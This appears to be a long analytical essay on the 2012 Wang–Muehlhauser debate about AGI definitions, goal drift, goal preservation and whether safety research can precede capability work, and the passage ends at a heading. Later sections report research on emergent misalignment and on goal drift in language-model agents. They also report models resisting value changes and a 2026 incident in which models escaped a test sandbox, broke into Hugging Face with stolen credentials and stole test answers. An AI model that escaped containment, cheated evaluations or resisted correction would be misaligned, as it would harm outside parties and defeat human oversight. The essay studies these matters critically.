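Legg and Hutter called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", and gave Wang's definition as an example of the wrong kind. They argued that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that people would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

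Wang replied that a theory can leave out details but not a defining feature. This assumes that limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence, which is the point in dispute. Legg and Hutter are closer to ordinary usage, since few people would say that a brilliant machine stopped being intelligent because it got unlimited memory. But Wang added that, whichever system deserves to be called intelligent, limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and giving a limited system more resources does not necessarily make it more like an unlimited one.

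Muehlhauser also wanted to avoid arguing over the word "intelligence". His 2011 essay *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* recommends that people who use the word differently drop it and say what they mean. He offered Wang "instrumental rationality" or "ability to achieve one's goals" instead.

Neither man discussed the word "efficiently" in Muehlhauser's definition. AIXI uses infinite computing power to make even a simple decision, so it is hard to call efficient. Muehlhauser counted AIXI-like systems as intelligent only "if implemented/approximated successfully", so AIXI itself is a difficult case for him too.

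### Whether Muehlhauser's conclusions cover NARS

Muehlhauser was not quite right when he told Wang that his own notion of AGI included Wang's "as a special case". A system that worked under AIKR and had a toddler's abilities would be intelligent by Wang's definition but would fall far short of Muehlhauser's AGI. Only AIKR systems that match people in virtually all domains fit both notions. The mistake barely weakens Muehlhauser's argument, because those are the systems the institute feared.

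Wang made a larger mistake when he said that the institute's kind of AGI "will never be built". Muehlhauser's definition does not require unlimited resources, and a version of NARS that outperformed people in almost every domain would meet it. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang thought humans were close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals, but Wang did not answer.

Wang's better objection was that a notion broad enough to cover both AIXI and NARS may be too broad to support any substantial conclusion. But a broad notion can support substantial conclusions. Physicists, for example, can derive a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine, whether it burns coal or petrol, from features that all heat engines share. Likewise, Muehlhauser's conclusions apply to NARS only if he drew them from features that NARS has.

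Wang claimed that most of them were about systems like AIXI, though he also wrote that he had no time to review *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* in detail. Two of that paper's footnotes contradict him with criticisms that apply to AIXI. In the first, Muehlhauser and Helm say they do not have in mind agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward. They doubt such an agent could become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. In the second, they criticise Legg's formal measure because it relies on a model in which the agent's computation has no "physical limits and costs".

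But Muehlhauser and Helm relied on a different idealisation, a "Golem Genie" with unprecedented power that takes its instructions literally and enforces whatever moral principles it receives, with great precision, throughout the universe. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience. A system like NARS, in which many goals compete for limited attention, might never pursue one goal so single-mindedly. Wang was wrong about the paper's connection to AIXI, but his general complaint has some force against the genie.

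Muehlhauser could reply, as he did to Goertzel, that real machines approximate the ideal. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* defended such ideals, writing that rejecting general models like AIXI is like wanting aeroplanes without fluid dynamics. The comparison is too favourable to AIXI, because engineers can test fluid dynamics against real aircraft, but nobody can run AIXI to see whether practical systems behave like it.

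Even the version of AIXI that considers only short, fast programs needs what Yudkowsky calls an "unphysically large finite computer". There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to make a single decision. Anyone who applies a result about AIXI to NARS therefore has to show separately that the two would act alike in the relevant respect.

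### Which claims need an ideal reasoner

The institute's claims differ in how much they assume about the machine.

| Claim | What it assumes | Does it cover a limited system? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could surpass people at achieving goals in almost every domain | Human ability is not close to the maximum | Yes |
| A very capable machine with harmful goals would be dangerous | The machine pursues its goals competently | Yes, for as long as it has those goals |
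| The machine would seek more computing power | Computing power helps with its goals, and the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits | Yes, where the assumption holds |
| The machine would exploit any flaw in the way people stated its goals | It searches almost perfectly and follows one ranking of outcomes strictly | Only in part |
| The machine would protect its final goals permanently | Its final goals stay fixed while it learns | Wang denied the assumption |

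AIKR strengthens the claim about computing power. AIXI has no use for a faster computer because its computing power is already infinite. A system that never has enough time or memory can almost always do better with more of both, so Wang's assumption gives it a reason to acquire them, though it might still decide that this was not worth doing.

The intelligence explosion is not a result about AIXI either. AIXI chooses actions in a world that does not contain its own program, so it cannot represent improving itself. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers connecting the output of the limited version of AIXI to its own code, and notes that the result would no longer be the same model. One commenter expected such an agent to quickly replace itself with a successor that did nothing useful, because it would start without a good understanding of self-modification. A real system could learn how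 its own code works, so this defect in the model is not evidence against self-improvement.

Muehlhauser also claimed that the more knowledge and resources a machine has, the more confidently people can predict its success. He wrote that a superintelligence whose only final goal is to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes will almost certainly do so. This prediction requires the machine to be competent at one task, but not to have an infinite computer. Such predictions are less reliable for a machine that is clever but ignorant of its situation, and Wang thought that kind of machine could do damage by accident.

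### How language models fit the definitions

Today's large language models resemble neither AIXI nor NARS. Developers train them to predict text using an enormous collection of examples, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Under Muehlhauser's definition, only their performance matters. The best models match or surpass skilled people at many tasks done on a computer, but people still do much physical work better, so the models do not yet match people in virtually all domains, as the definition requires.

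They fit Wang's definition only partly. They run on finite hardware and accept almost any text, including contradictory statements and tasks their makers did not foresee. Developers can limit how long the models reason. But a model's network usually stays the same after training. The model can use what it reads during a conversation, and some products save notes for later, but it does not continually revise all its beliefs as NARS is supposed to.

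In a talk at Temple, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) also said that language models can learn reasoning rules only as further beliefs. He distinguished a learned belief, such as "if there is lightning, there will be thunder", from the rule that lets someone who holds it and sees lightning conclude that thunder is coming. If the rule were just one more belief, the reasoner would need another rule to apply it, and so on, a puzzle Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Wang builds such rules into NARS. Language models, he said, solve many reasoning problems without a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense. He praised their simplicity and efficiency but considered their reasoning unreliable and hard to justify.

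Language models have become much better at mathematics since that talk. Wang had noted that new versions usually fix some earlier failures. His claim is about how the models work, so good results cannot refute it. It also offers little reassurance about safety, because a machine that can break into a power grid is dangerous whether or not its steps count as reasoning. Muehlhauser's definition is more useful for judging how much harm a system could do, and Wang's for predicting how the system will change with experience.

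Language models also make Wang's definition harder to defend by his own standards. He wrote in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a good definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. A definition that excluded language models would depart from common usage, since almost everyone calls them AI. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had already argued for a wider definition in a reply to Wang, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020).

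### NARS today

Wang is still developing NARS at Temple. In 2025 he published a second edition of his book on its logic, and his home page, *Dr. Pei Wang*, announces a new book in Chinese on intelligence as adaptation. NARS has several versions, including the open-source OpenNARS. Current work covers how the system divides its attention, how it receives and produces information, and how it monitors and controls itself. One offshoot, NarsGPT, uses a language model as a tool.

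Applications of NARS so far are narrow. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a driver collision warning project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and work with Cisco on detecting unusual events in cities, both combining NARS with other techniques. Student projects in Wang's spring 2026 course at Temple University, *Artificial General Intelligence*, include a medical diagnosis recommender and a program for choosing basketball players. More than thirty years after Wang described the first versions, NARS remains far below human ability in most domains, so it cannot yet show how a powerful system built on AIKR would behave.

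## Wang on whether an AI's goals come from design or education

Wang expected any real AGI to change its goals as it learned, whatever goals its makers had given it. He told Muehlhauser that a friendly AI would therefore be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". The institute wanted to settle an AI's values before the AI became powerful. If Wang was right, that plan could fail even if someone worked out the right values and how to program them.

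### Wang's argument

Wang started from his definition of intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources. He gave a short version of the argument in his letters and a longer one in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system can rarely achieve a goal with a single action, so it derives further goals, using its beliefs about what leads to what.
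2. Those beliefs only summarise the system's experience and may be wrong, so a derived goal need not serve the goal it came from.
3. The system lacks the time and memory to keep checking each derived goal against its origin. It pursues derived goals independently, and some of them come to dominate.
4. The system's conduct therefore depends on its experience as well as on its first goals.
5. People who want the system to behave well must mainly control its experience, which means educating it.

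Wang calls the goals that people give a system *original* and the goals it works out for itself *derived*. In an animal, the innate drives are original and every other motive is derived. A student might take a job in a bookshop to pay the rent, come to love old books, and a few years later spend the rent money on them. His love of books grew out of the goal of paying the rent and now conflicts with it.

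In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described how motives become independent in this way, and called it the functional autonomy of motives. Wang calls the result "goal alienation". He thinks it explains much that people admire, including art, games and scientists' love of research for its own sake. He says a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer.

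The third step of Wang's argument is the weakest. Wang is right that a limited system cannot check every derived goal all the time, but it might not have to. An AI could periodically re-examine the few derived goals that take up most of its effort, much as a company audits its largest expenses once a year without examining every receipt. Wang's argument shows that some derived goals will go unchecked, but not that the system will end up far from its original goals.

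Wang also told Muehlhauser that intelligence is "morally neutral". He thought people could give an intelligent system any goals at the start, and that different experiences could later lead the same system to very different goals. He did not expect a system to become kinder just by becoming more intelligent. His view is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Goertzel thought irrelevant in practice.

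### Disagreement and ignorance

Wang thought that even if an AI's goals never changed, its designers would have trouble deciding what those goals should be, because people are "not well known for reaching consensus on almost anything". This is a fair objection to the institute's plan, but it applies to education too. Parents often choose different schools because they disagree about what a child should learn to value. Muehlhauser proposed to get around the problem with an AI that would learn human values and extrapolate them.

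An AI with good goals could also do harm out of ignorance. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to protect a family might mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner and produce toxic gas. Muehlhauser agreed that goals alone do not determine what a system does, but replied that a system with more knowledge and resources is more likely to achieve its goals. Wang answered that no system ever has enough knowledge or resources.

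The two men were describing different dangers. Once the cleaning robot learns what the gas does, it will open the windows and never mix the chemicals again, but a robot that wanted to poison the family would use the same knowledge to do it better. Wang was right that an ignorant system can't be guaranteed safe, but people can usually recover from its mistakes unless the damage is permanent.

Wang concluded that nobody can guarantee that an AI will be safe or friendly. He argued that adding logic or probability theory to the design would not help, because a proof covers only statements within a theory, not how a machine will behave in the world. He still thought researchers should make AI as safe as their best judgement allowed.

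### How goals compete in NARS

Wang explained the mechanism more fully in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), a paper for the December AGI conference in Oxford. Bostrom's institute hosted the conference, and Bostrom spoke there about the goals of advanced AGIs.

An ordinary program has simple goals. A program that sorts a list stops when the list is sorted, and it does not interfere with one that plays music. Wang expected an AGI to have some goals it can never finish, such as avoiding damage, and some that conflict with one another. He also expected it to have goals that nobody gave it and nobody could have predicted from its design.

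Wang's system, NARS, derives goals by working backwards through its beliefs. If B is a goal and NARS has a belief that A leads to B, then A becomes a candidate goal. NARS does not act on a candidate immediately, because pursuing it might ruin something more important. It first updates A's *desire-value*, a record of the evidence that A is worth bringing about.

Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, give the rule for acting on it. Like a belief in NARS, a desire-value consists of a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*. NARS combines them into an expected desirability:

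d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

It actively pursues the goal only if *d* is above a threshold, which makes the system more or less cautious.

Suppose a household robot runs NARS, and its owner gives it the goal of keeping her healthy. The robot believes that clean floors prevent illness, so it derives the goal of vacuuming. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each derivation counts as one piece of evidence and the threshold is 0.8.

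| Evidence about vacuuming | f | c | d | Does the robot vacuum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 piece for | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| 4 for | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 for, 1 against | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | No |
| 8 for, 1 against | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes |

The robot gets evidence against vacuuming when its owner comes home from an operation and it learns that noise slows her recovery. It stops if it had only four pieces of evidence in favour of vacuuming, but if it had eight, it keeps vacuuming beside her bed, even though her health was its only reason to start. It will eventually stop if it keeps noticing the harm.

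Attention can separate the goals further. NARS gives each task a priority that fades with time, and deletes the lowest-priority tasks when memory runs short. Vacuuming comes up every day and has clear steps, while "keep the owner healthy" is vague and seldom leads to anything new. The robot might therefore spend most of its time vacuuming. Hahm and colleagues accept that, over a very long lifetime, a NARS system may stop pursuing its original goals.

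Competition between goals can also make a system safer. Hahm and colleagues describe a car that runs NARS and has been told to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the car derives evidence for braking and against driving on, so it brakes. A car whose only goal was to drive forward would have no reason to brake.

Wang relied on this kind of restraint in his reply to Omohundro. In his paper, he called goals such as self-protection and acquiring resources very likely, but added that a system with other goals will not necessarily pursue these at all costs. He thought the solution was to keep a dangerous goal from becoming dominant rather than prevent it from forming.

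That solution works only while the restraining goals stay strong, and Wang had just explained how experience can weaken any goal. Under his theory, a machine is less likely to be single-minded, but the goals that restrain it are also less dependable.

One reader of a LessWrong post about the paper could not tell whether Wang thought inconsistent goals were unavoidable or desirable. Wang mainly meant that they were unavoidable, because a system with limited resources cannot guarantee that its derived goals will agree with its original ones. But he did not regret this, and observed that human nature had grown out of animal nature and diverged from it.

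### Whether a system would protect its final goals

Muehlhauser replied on 19 April that an AGI would adapt its instrumental goals as it learned but would have reason to preserve its final ones. He quoted Bostrom, who argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future. For example, a woman who wants a forest to survive has reason to refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to trees, because she would then stop protecting it.

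Wang sorts goals by where they came from, whereas Muehlhauser's distinction between final and instrumental goals sorts them by their current role. The student's love of old books is both derived, because it came from his job, and final, because he wants the books for their own sake. Muehlhauser answered as if Wang had said only that a system changes its means, but Wang had made the stronger claim that a means can become an end and displace the end it once served.

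Bostrom's argument still applies to some extent to a system like NARS. The household robot could come to believe that its owner is more likely to stay healthy if it keeps caring about her health. By NARS's own rule, it would then derive the goal of preserving that concern. But this goal would compete with others for attention, and the robot might neglect it or fail to see which experiences were weakening the concern. Similarly, many people worry about losing their ideals and some take precautions, but few keep the same values for life. A more capable system would probably be better at noticing and preventing such changes.

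A LessWrong reader defended Muehlhauser's side in the comments on the dialogue with a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips. The machine considers rewriting itself to value stored energy. It predicts what it will have when it has used up the galaxy:

| Choice | Paperclips | Stored energy |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ megajoules |
| Keep the goal | 10³² | Not counted |

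The machine judges both futures by its current goal, which doesn't take energy into account. Keeping that goal yields a hundred times as many paperclips, so the machine keeps it without needing a special rule against changing its goal.

Another commenter suggested that a machine able to inspect its own code would compare many possible goals and adopt whichever scored best. A third person replied that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal by how many paperclips would result, not by how well it could score on that goal, and that a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

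The reasoning is valid, but it assumes a machine that ranks all outcomes by one fixed goal, and Wang denied that an AGI would work like this. Suppose the machine already values both paperclips and stored energy. If it stays as it is, it will have 10³² paperclips and no stored energy. If it changes, it will have 10³⁰ paperclips and 10³⁰ megajoules. When one megajoule is worth one paperclip to it, changing is worth only 2 × 10³⁰ paperclips, so it stays the same. When one megajoule is worth more than 99 paperclips, it changes. On Wang's account, experience keeps altering such weights, so the machine might reject the change at first and accept it later. It might also never make the comparison, because its goals can shift through many small changes in attention without any decision.

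A defender of the example could answer that all the machine's goals together amount to one goal. Wang's paper grants that this is mathematically possible, just as several forces on an object add up to one, but the total changes as the separate goals change. At each moment the machine would have some reason to preserve its current mix of goals, and its success would depend on how well it understood and controlled its own learning.

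In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer make a general version of the objection, arguing that decision theory and reinforcement learning are unsuitable for AGI because they assume more knowledge and resources than an AGI will have. This is advice about how to build an AGI, and someone might ignore it. If a machine with one fixed goal became powerful, the paperclip reasoning would apply to it even if Wang would not call it intelligent.

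Bostrom allowed for exceptions just after the passage Muehlhauser quoted. An agent might change a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it, or because it wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. Storage would matter for any system that is short of memory, as Wang says every intelligent system is. However, NARS can lose a goal without making the calculated choice that Bostrom describes.

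Wang ended the correspondence the next day without addressing the argument about final goals. Goertzel later criticized the paperclip example on different grounds in *Open-Ended Motivations*, blaming it on the habit of treating a system's goals as separate from the system. He writes that an open-ended intelligence would not cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy it as an individual. This would deter only a system that values its own individuality more than paperclips, and the dispute is about whether an AGI would.

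### The comparison with children

Wang compared AI designers to parents. He wrote that nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal. In the chapter on education in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he divides an AI's life into stages. Its makers write a core program that never changes and attach the sensors and tools it will use. They may also put some initial beliefs and goals in its memory, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Teachers then control what it experiences, and let it explore freely when it is mature enough. Its makers can also copy an educated system's memory into a new system, which needs no schooling.

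Design has a bigger part in this plan than Wang's slogan suggests. The core program determines how experience turns into goals, so the same lessons could have different results with a different core. A LessWrong reader made this point by arguing that no upbringing could make people as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because people are born with an instinct for self-preservation.

The same problem arises with kindness. Children who learn to share usually have some inborn capacity for sympathy, shame and attachment to the people who teach them. A machine without these might learn from the same lessons only that sharing earns praise. The problem is worse if the core is morally neutral, as Wang holds, because teachers would then have to supply through experience what a child partly inherits.

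Readers also disagreed about how well education works on people. One thought humanity was so bad at raising children that Wang's comparison was a reason not to build AGI at all. Another replied that children mostly grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan, and that an AI as good as the average person would be good enough. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The analogy is weakest on this point, because most adults live among people of roughly equal strength, with police and courts to deal with those whose education failed, while a superhuman AI might face no such check.

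People teaching an AI would have some advantages over parents. One reader pointed out that they could monitor the system's thoughts, raise it in a controlled virtual world and copy the versions that turned out well. But to monitor its thoughts, they would have to understand them, and a system that recognised its surroundings as a test might behave better there than elsewhere.

Wang considered it practically impossible to control all of a complicated system's experience, and added that a system controlled this way would be too predictable to be fully intelligent. But if later experience can override the goals that designers install, it can also override the goals that teachers instil, and he did not resolve this difficulty. He wrote that education is "not a one-time event", so he presumably expected teachers to go on correcting the system. They can do so only if the system lets them, and a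 system that protected its final goals, as Muehlhauser predicted, would have a reason to refuse.

### Goertzel's plan to raise OpenCog

Goertzel had a similar plan for OpenCog. In January 2012 he told Muehlhauser that teaching the system and working with it would be just as important as programming it. He estimated that the design was "maybe 50% implemented". He expected the completed system to have a childlike mind with a few exceptional abilities, and to learn about the world, humanity and itself from its teachers, roughly as children do.

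Goertzel was more hopeful than Wang, who thought education could make an AI safer but could not guarantee anything. But Goertzel also meant to give OpenCog friendly goals and a roughly human-like design, so he was not relying on education alone.

Nobody has been able to test the plan, because OpenCog never produced the childlike general mind that Goertzel wanted to teach. Hanson Robotics did use OpenCog in some demonstrations of its humanoid robot Sophia. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel and colleagues presented a new version of the system that they were rewriting mostly from scratch, and he was still developing it in 2025.

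### Goal change in trained models

Language models provide better evidence, although neither Wang nor Muehlhauser had them in mind. Developers train these models on examples and feedback, which is more like education than the programming the institute had planned. The resemblance is limited, because a trained model's behavior usually varies only with its input during a task, whereas NARS revises its goals as it reasons.

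Even that can be enough to shift a model's goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents an explicit goal at the start of a long task, then put them in situations that favoured a competing goal. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to imitate patterns in the text as the task got longer.

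This supports Wang's claim that experience affects which goals a system acts on. It does not show that goals change in the way he described, because a model that copies its own earlier behaviour is not deriving new goals from its beliefs. The best agent's consistency is equally weak evidence for Muehlhauser's view, since an agent can follow its instructions for a long time without having any reason to protect them.

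Training can cause much larger changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's. The harmful answers included the opinion that AIs should enslave humans.

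In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on these examples did not become generally hostile. So what a model learns from an action depends on the apparent reason for it. Any good teacher would expect this of a child, who learns something different from hearing her father lie to a burglar than from hearing him lie to a customer.

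These results are the best support for Wang's argument. Nobody told the model to be hostile, and hostility does not follow logically from bad code, yet a narrow experience changed its behaviour broadly. But the results also show how badly education can go wrong, because the model learned a much broader lesson than the examples contained. Correction can be easy, at least in such cases. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

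Some developers now deliberately try to teach reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced a document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. It also tells Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it. Anthropic gives safety this priority because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

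The constitution combines the two approaches. People wrote its values down beforehand, as the institute wanted, and it explains them to a learner, as Wang would recommend. Its instruction about oversight also addresses the difficulty in Wang's plan, since teachers can correct a failed education only if the student allows it. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), called the character of AI models the most underrated way to improve the future. This is an opinion about how much such training matters and doesn't show how well it works.

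Muehlhauser's prediction also has some experimental support, since models have sometimes resisted changes to their values when they had reason to expect those changes. If more capable models do this more often, the order of the lessons will matter a lot, because a model that learned the wrong values early might use what it learned later to keep them.

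## Wang on whether safety research can come first

Muehlhauser wanted researchers to work out as much as possible about safety before anyone knew how to build an AGI. Wang thought this was the wrong order, because nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works.

### The proposal and Wang's objections

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety research to speed up and capability research to slow down, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Muehlhauser called this "differential technological development", which means changing the order in which technologies arrive. He told Wang on 10 April 2012 that the field was doing the opposite, since almost all AGI resources went into capability research.

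Wang objected partly because of his views on the definition of AGI and on education. He also argued that only AI research would show which kind of AGI was possible, and that the institute was therefore asking people to slow down because of a guess. He wrote that banning research over imaginary risks "damages humanity no less than risky research".

Muehlhauser had asked for a slowdown, not a ban, and he didn't think the risks were imaginary. Wang's claim of equal damage is also doubtful. During a ten-year delay, people would die whom an AGI might have cured, but extinction would remove the benefits of AGI for good. Delay could still be the worse choice if the risk was small enough, and Wang thought nobody knew enough to say whether it was.

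Wang added that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI approach had serious conceptual problems, and that AGI researchers had ignored it because they had "not bothered to criticize it". One reader pointed out that Hibbard, Goertzel and the AI researcher Shane Legg had all criticised it. Muehlhauser conceded more than Wang had asked, writing that Friendly AI might be incoherent and "looks impossible right now", but that hard problems often look impossible until somebody has a few key insights. He thought it might be the only way to secure a good future, which is a reason to look for a solution but doesn't make one more likely to exist.

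### The bird flu comparison

Wang concluded that only "more research on all related topics" could make AGI safer. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang believed this of every subject, and gave the example of the H5N1 bird flu virus, which the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. He asked whether people should vigorously research how to make it even deadlier to humans. Muehlhauser said he was only trying to understand why Wang rejected a slowdown, not comparing AGI with viruses in general.

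Wang did not mention the virus in his reply. He wrote that nobody had the evidence or argument to justify asking others to slow their research, although the institute was free to promote its own work and recruit people to it.

The example shows that more research does not always bring more safety, but Wang had claimed only that it would for AGI. A reader defended him, arguing that scientists understand flu well enough to tell which changes are dangerous, whereas AGI research was more like virology in 1892, when Dmitri Ivanovsky was studying a disease of tobacco plants. The reader thought it would have been absurd to tell Ivanovsky to stop until he knew that viruses were safe to study. But Ivanovsky's experiments could not have killed everyone, and Wang had accepted that AGI might be an existential risk.

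Another reader compared AI to fire, which cooks food but also burns down houses, and argued that people had gained from fire overall. When someone objected that fire cannot kill all of humanity, the reader distinguished science from technology: schools teach atomic theory, but nobody hands out atomic bombs. This distinction is less useful for software, because publishing a working program gives away both the knowledge and the technology.

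Flu research was a better precedent than either man noticed. In January 2012 Fouchier and about forty other scientists agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, without proof that an accident would happen, and the pause lasted about a year. However, flu researchers were a small group who depended on public funding and could see who was taking part, so a pause was easier to arrange among them than it would be among companies competing for customers.

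### Open problems and "baby AGIs"

On 12 April Wang wrote that people would learn how to educate an AGI mostly by "interacting with baby AGIs", as parents learn by raising children. He did not think anyone could prove a theory of AGI education in advance.

Muehlhauser replied with a list of open problems, most of which, he said, did not require anyone to know how to build an AGI. The list was probably his own *So You Want to Save the World*, which sorts the problems into safe designs, safe goals and strategy. Some of them are clearly suitable for pen and paper:

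- **Changing concepts.** An AI may have a goal that depends on a mistaken picture of the world. A machine built in 1750 to store heat, which many scientists then considered a fluid, would need to know what its goal meant once it learned that heat is motion.
- **Reasoning about one's own choices.** An AI offered $5 or $10 might reason that it always takes the larger amount, so if it took the $5, then $5 would have to be the larger amount. It would then take the $5.
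- **Human preferences.** People's choices are inconsistent, so researchers need a way to work out what people want before they can give an AI the same goals.
- **Uncertainty about mathematics.** An AI faces the same difficulty as the person with the hundred-digit number.

The institute's researchers later used logical induction to make progress on the last problem without an AGI. So Wang was wrong if he meant that no useful theory could come before AGI. But solutions to such problems make an AGI safe only if its builders can use them, and nobody knew what the AGI would look like.

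Muehlhauser also admitted that the list was preliminary and that he had probably stated all the problems poorly. He wrote in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* that the list covered broad categories but did not explain the institute's technical research agenda, much of which he thought should stay secret. This made it harder for an outsider like Wang to judge whether there was serious work to do.

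One reader thought the institute should take seriously Wang's point that it might have to build small, controllable models and observe their behavior, rather than work everything out on paper and then launch the AI. Another replied that testing a self-improving AI could accidentally release it, and expected that after a thousand uneventful tests somebody would get careless, perhaps turning off a firewall to look at Facebook. A third was confident that people able to engineer advanced intelligence could also engineer ways to restrain it.

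Something like the feared escape happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into the company Hugging Face and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the test.

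The incident supports both sides of the readers' argument. Testing an immature system caused harm outside the laboratory, which counts against the assumption that people can safely learn from baby AGIs. But people stopped the intrusion and learned from it, which would have been much harder if the system had been far more capable than they were.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to slow down

The strongest objection to Wang came from readers who accepted his premises. They argued that if nobody can guarantee that an AGI will be safe, people have more reason to slow down. One wrote that Wang had made a good case against funding safety research, since it might be impossible, but "no argument at all" against defunding capability research.

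A defender answered that it was too early to know whether Friendly AI was possible, and that a day might come when the only prudent choice was to stop AI research completely, "but today is not that day". A critic replied that Wang had not even considered changing the field's priorities and had concluded that everyone should carry on exactly as before.

Another reader explained why the order matters. Once people know how to build an AGI, somebody will probably build one soon, and can do so without knowing how to make it safe. The safety knowledge must therefore come first, or at the same time. Doing more research in every area does not ensure this.

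Suppose that at the present pace people will know how to build an AGI in 30 years and how to make it safe in 40. Changing the pace has different effects depending on whether safety research can proceed independently:

| Change | AGI possible | Safety solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 15 | Year 20 |
| Capability research goes half as fast, and safety research does not depend on it | Year 60 | Year 40 |
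| Capability research goes half as fast, and safety research takes ten years but can start only once AGI exists | Year 60 | Year 70 |

The third case is Muehlhauser's hope, and the fourth is an extreme version of Wang's view. If Wang was right, slowing down in 2012 would have postponed the dangerous period without shortening it. But that does not justify going ahead at full speed, because if people can learn about safety only from early AGIs, they need time to study them before building more powerful ones. Wang's premise therefore supports slowing down once early AGIs exist.

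There was still the practical objection that a slowdown might just give someone else the lead. One reader asked who could cut funding in a way that would prevent progress worldwide, and Hibbard also doubted that anyone could.

### Wang's and Goertzel's last letters

Wang ended the correspondence on 20 April, the day after Muehlhauser sent the list. He wrote that the dialogue had achieved its goal because both of them had made their beliefs clear. He thought that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time, and that each could analyse the beliefs in proper publications later. He left the arguments for readers to judge. He never commented on the open problems, so the dialogue ended just as they reached a question they could have settled case by case.

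Goertzel thought an intuition was enough to start a project but not to stop someone else's. He wrote that a ban in a modern democracy requires either an "ironclad" logical argument or "a lot of hysteria". He acknowledged that Muehlhauser had not said he wanted to halt AGI development.

This accurately described AGI research in 2012. But the burden of proof need not fall on the people who are worried, since a regulator can keep a new medicine off the market without an ironclad argument that it will kill anyone. Goertzel's two options also left out ordinary evidence, such as an accident or a failed test.

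### Theory and experiment since 2012

The institute kept working on theory for years. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that designing a safe superhuman system requires theory that designing an unsafe one does not, and that researchers could start on this theory immediately. It focused on problems that people could not leave to early AIs.

Yet some people who discussed the institute's strategy also thought they had to build systems. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker wanted to know how many disastrous designs lie close to a Friendly one, and expected to find out "from trying to build the systems" rather than "from a philosopher's chair". Wang could have made the same argument about education.

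In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders had concluded that technical work on the problem, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed in time. One result is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep today's safe applications. MIRI had lost confidence in the first half of the 2012 proposal, faster safety research, and asked for a much stronger version of the second half.

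This counts against Muehlhauser's hope that a head start on theory would be a practical route to safety. It was not a concession to Wang, though, because MIRI's leaders were complaining about time. They did not conclude that safety theory was useless or that working with real systems would be enough.

Wang's prediction about method has held up better. Much of the safety research of 2025 and 2026 consists of testing or retraining working models. In 2012, nobody could have run the experiments on goal drift or on models trained to write insecure code, because the models they required did not exist. The insecure-code result would have been especially hard to predict from theory.

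Language models are not baby AGIs in Wang's sense, but their development complicates his stronger claim that people must know how to build an AGI before they can make it safe. Engineers have learned how to build very capable models, which made experiments possible, but they still cannot reliably control the models.

### Slowdown proposals in 2026

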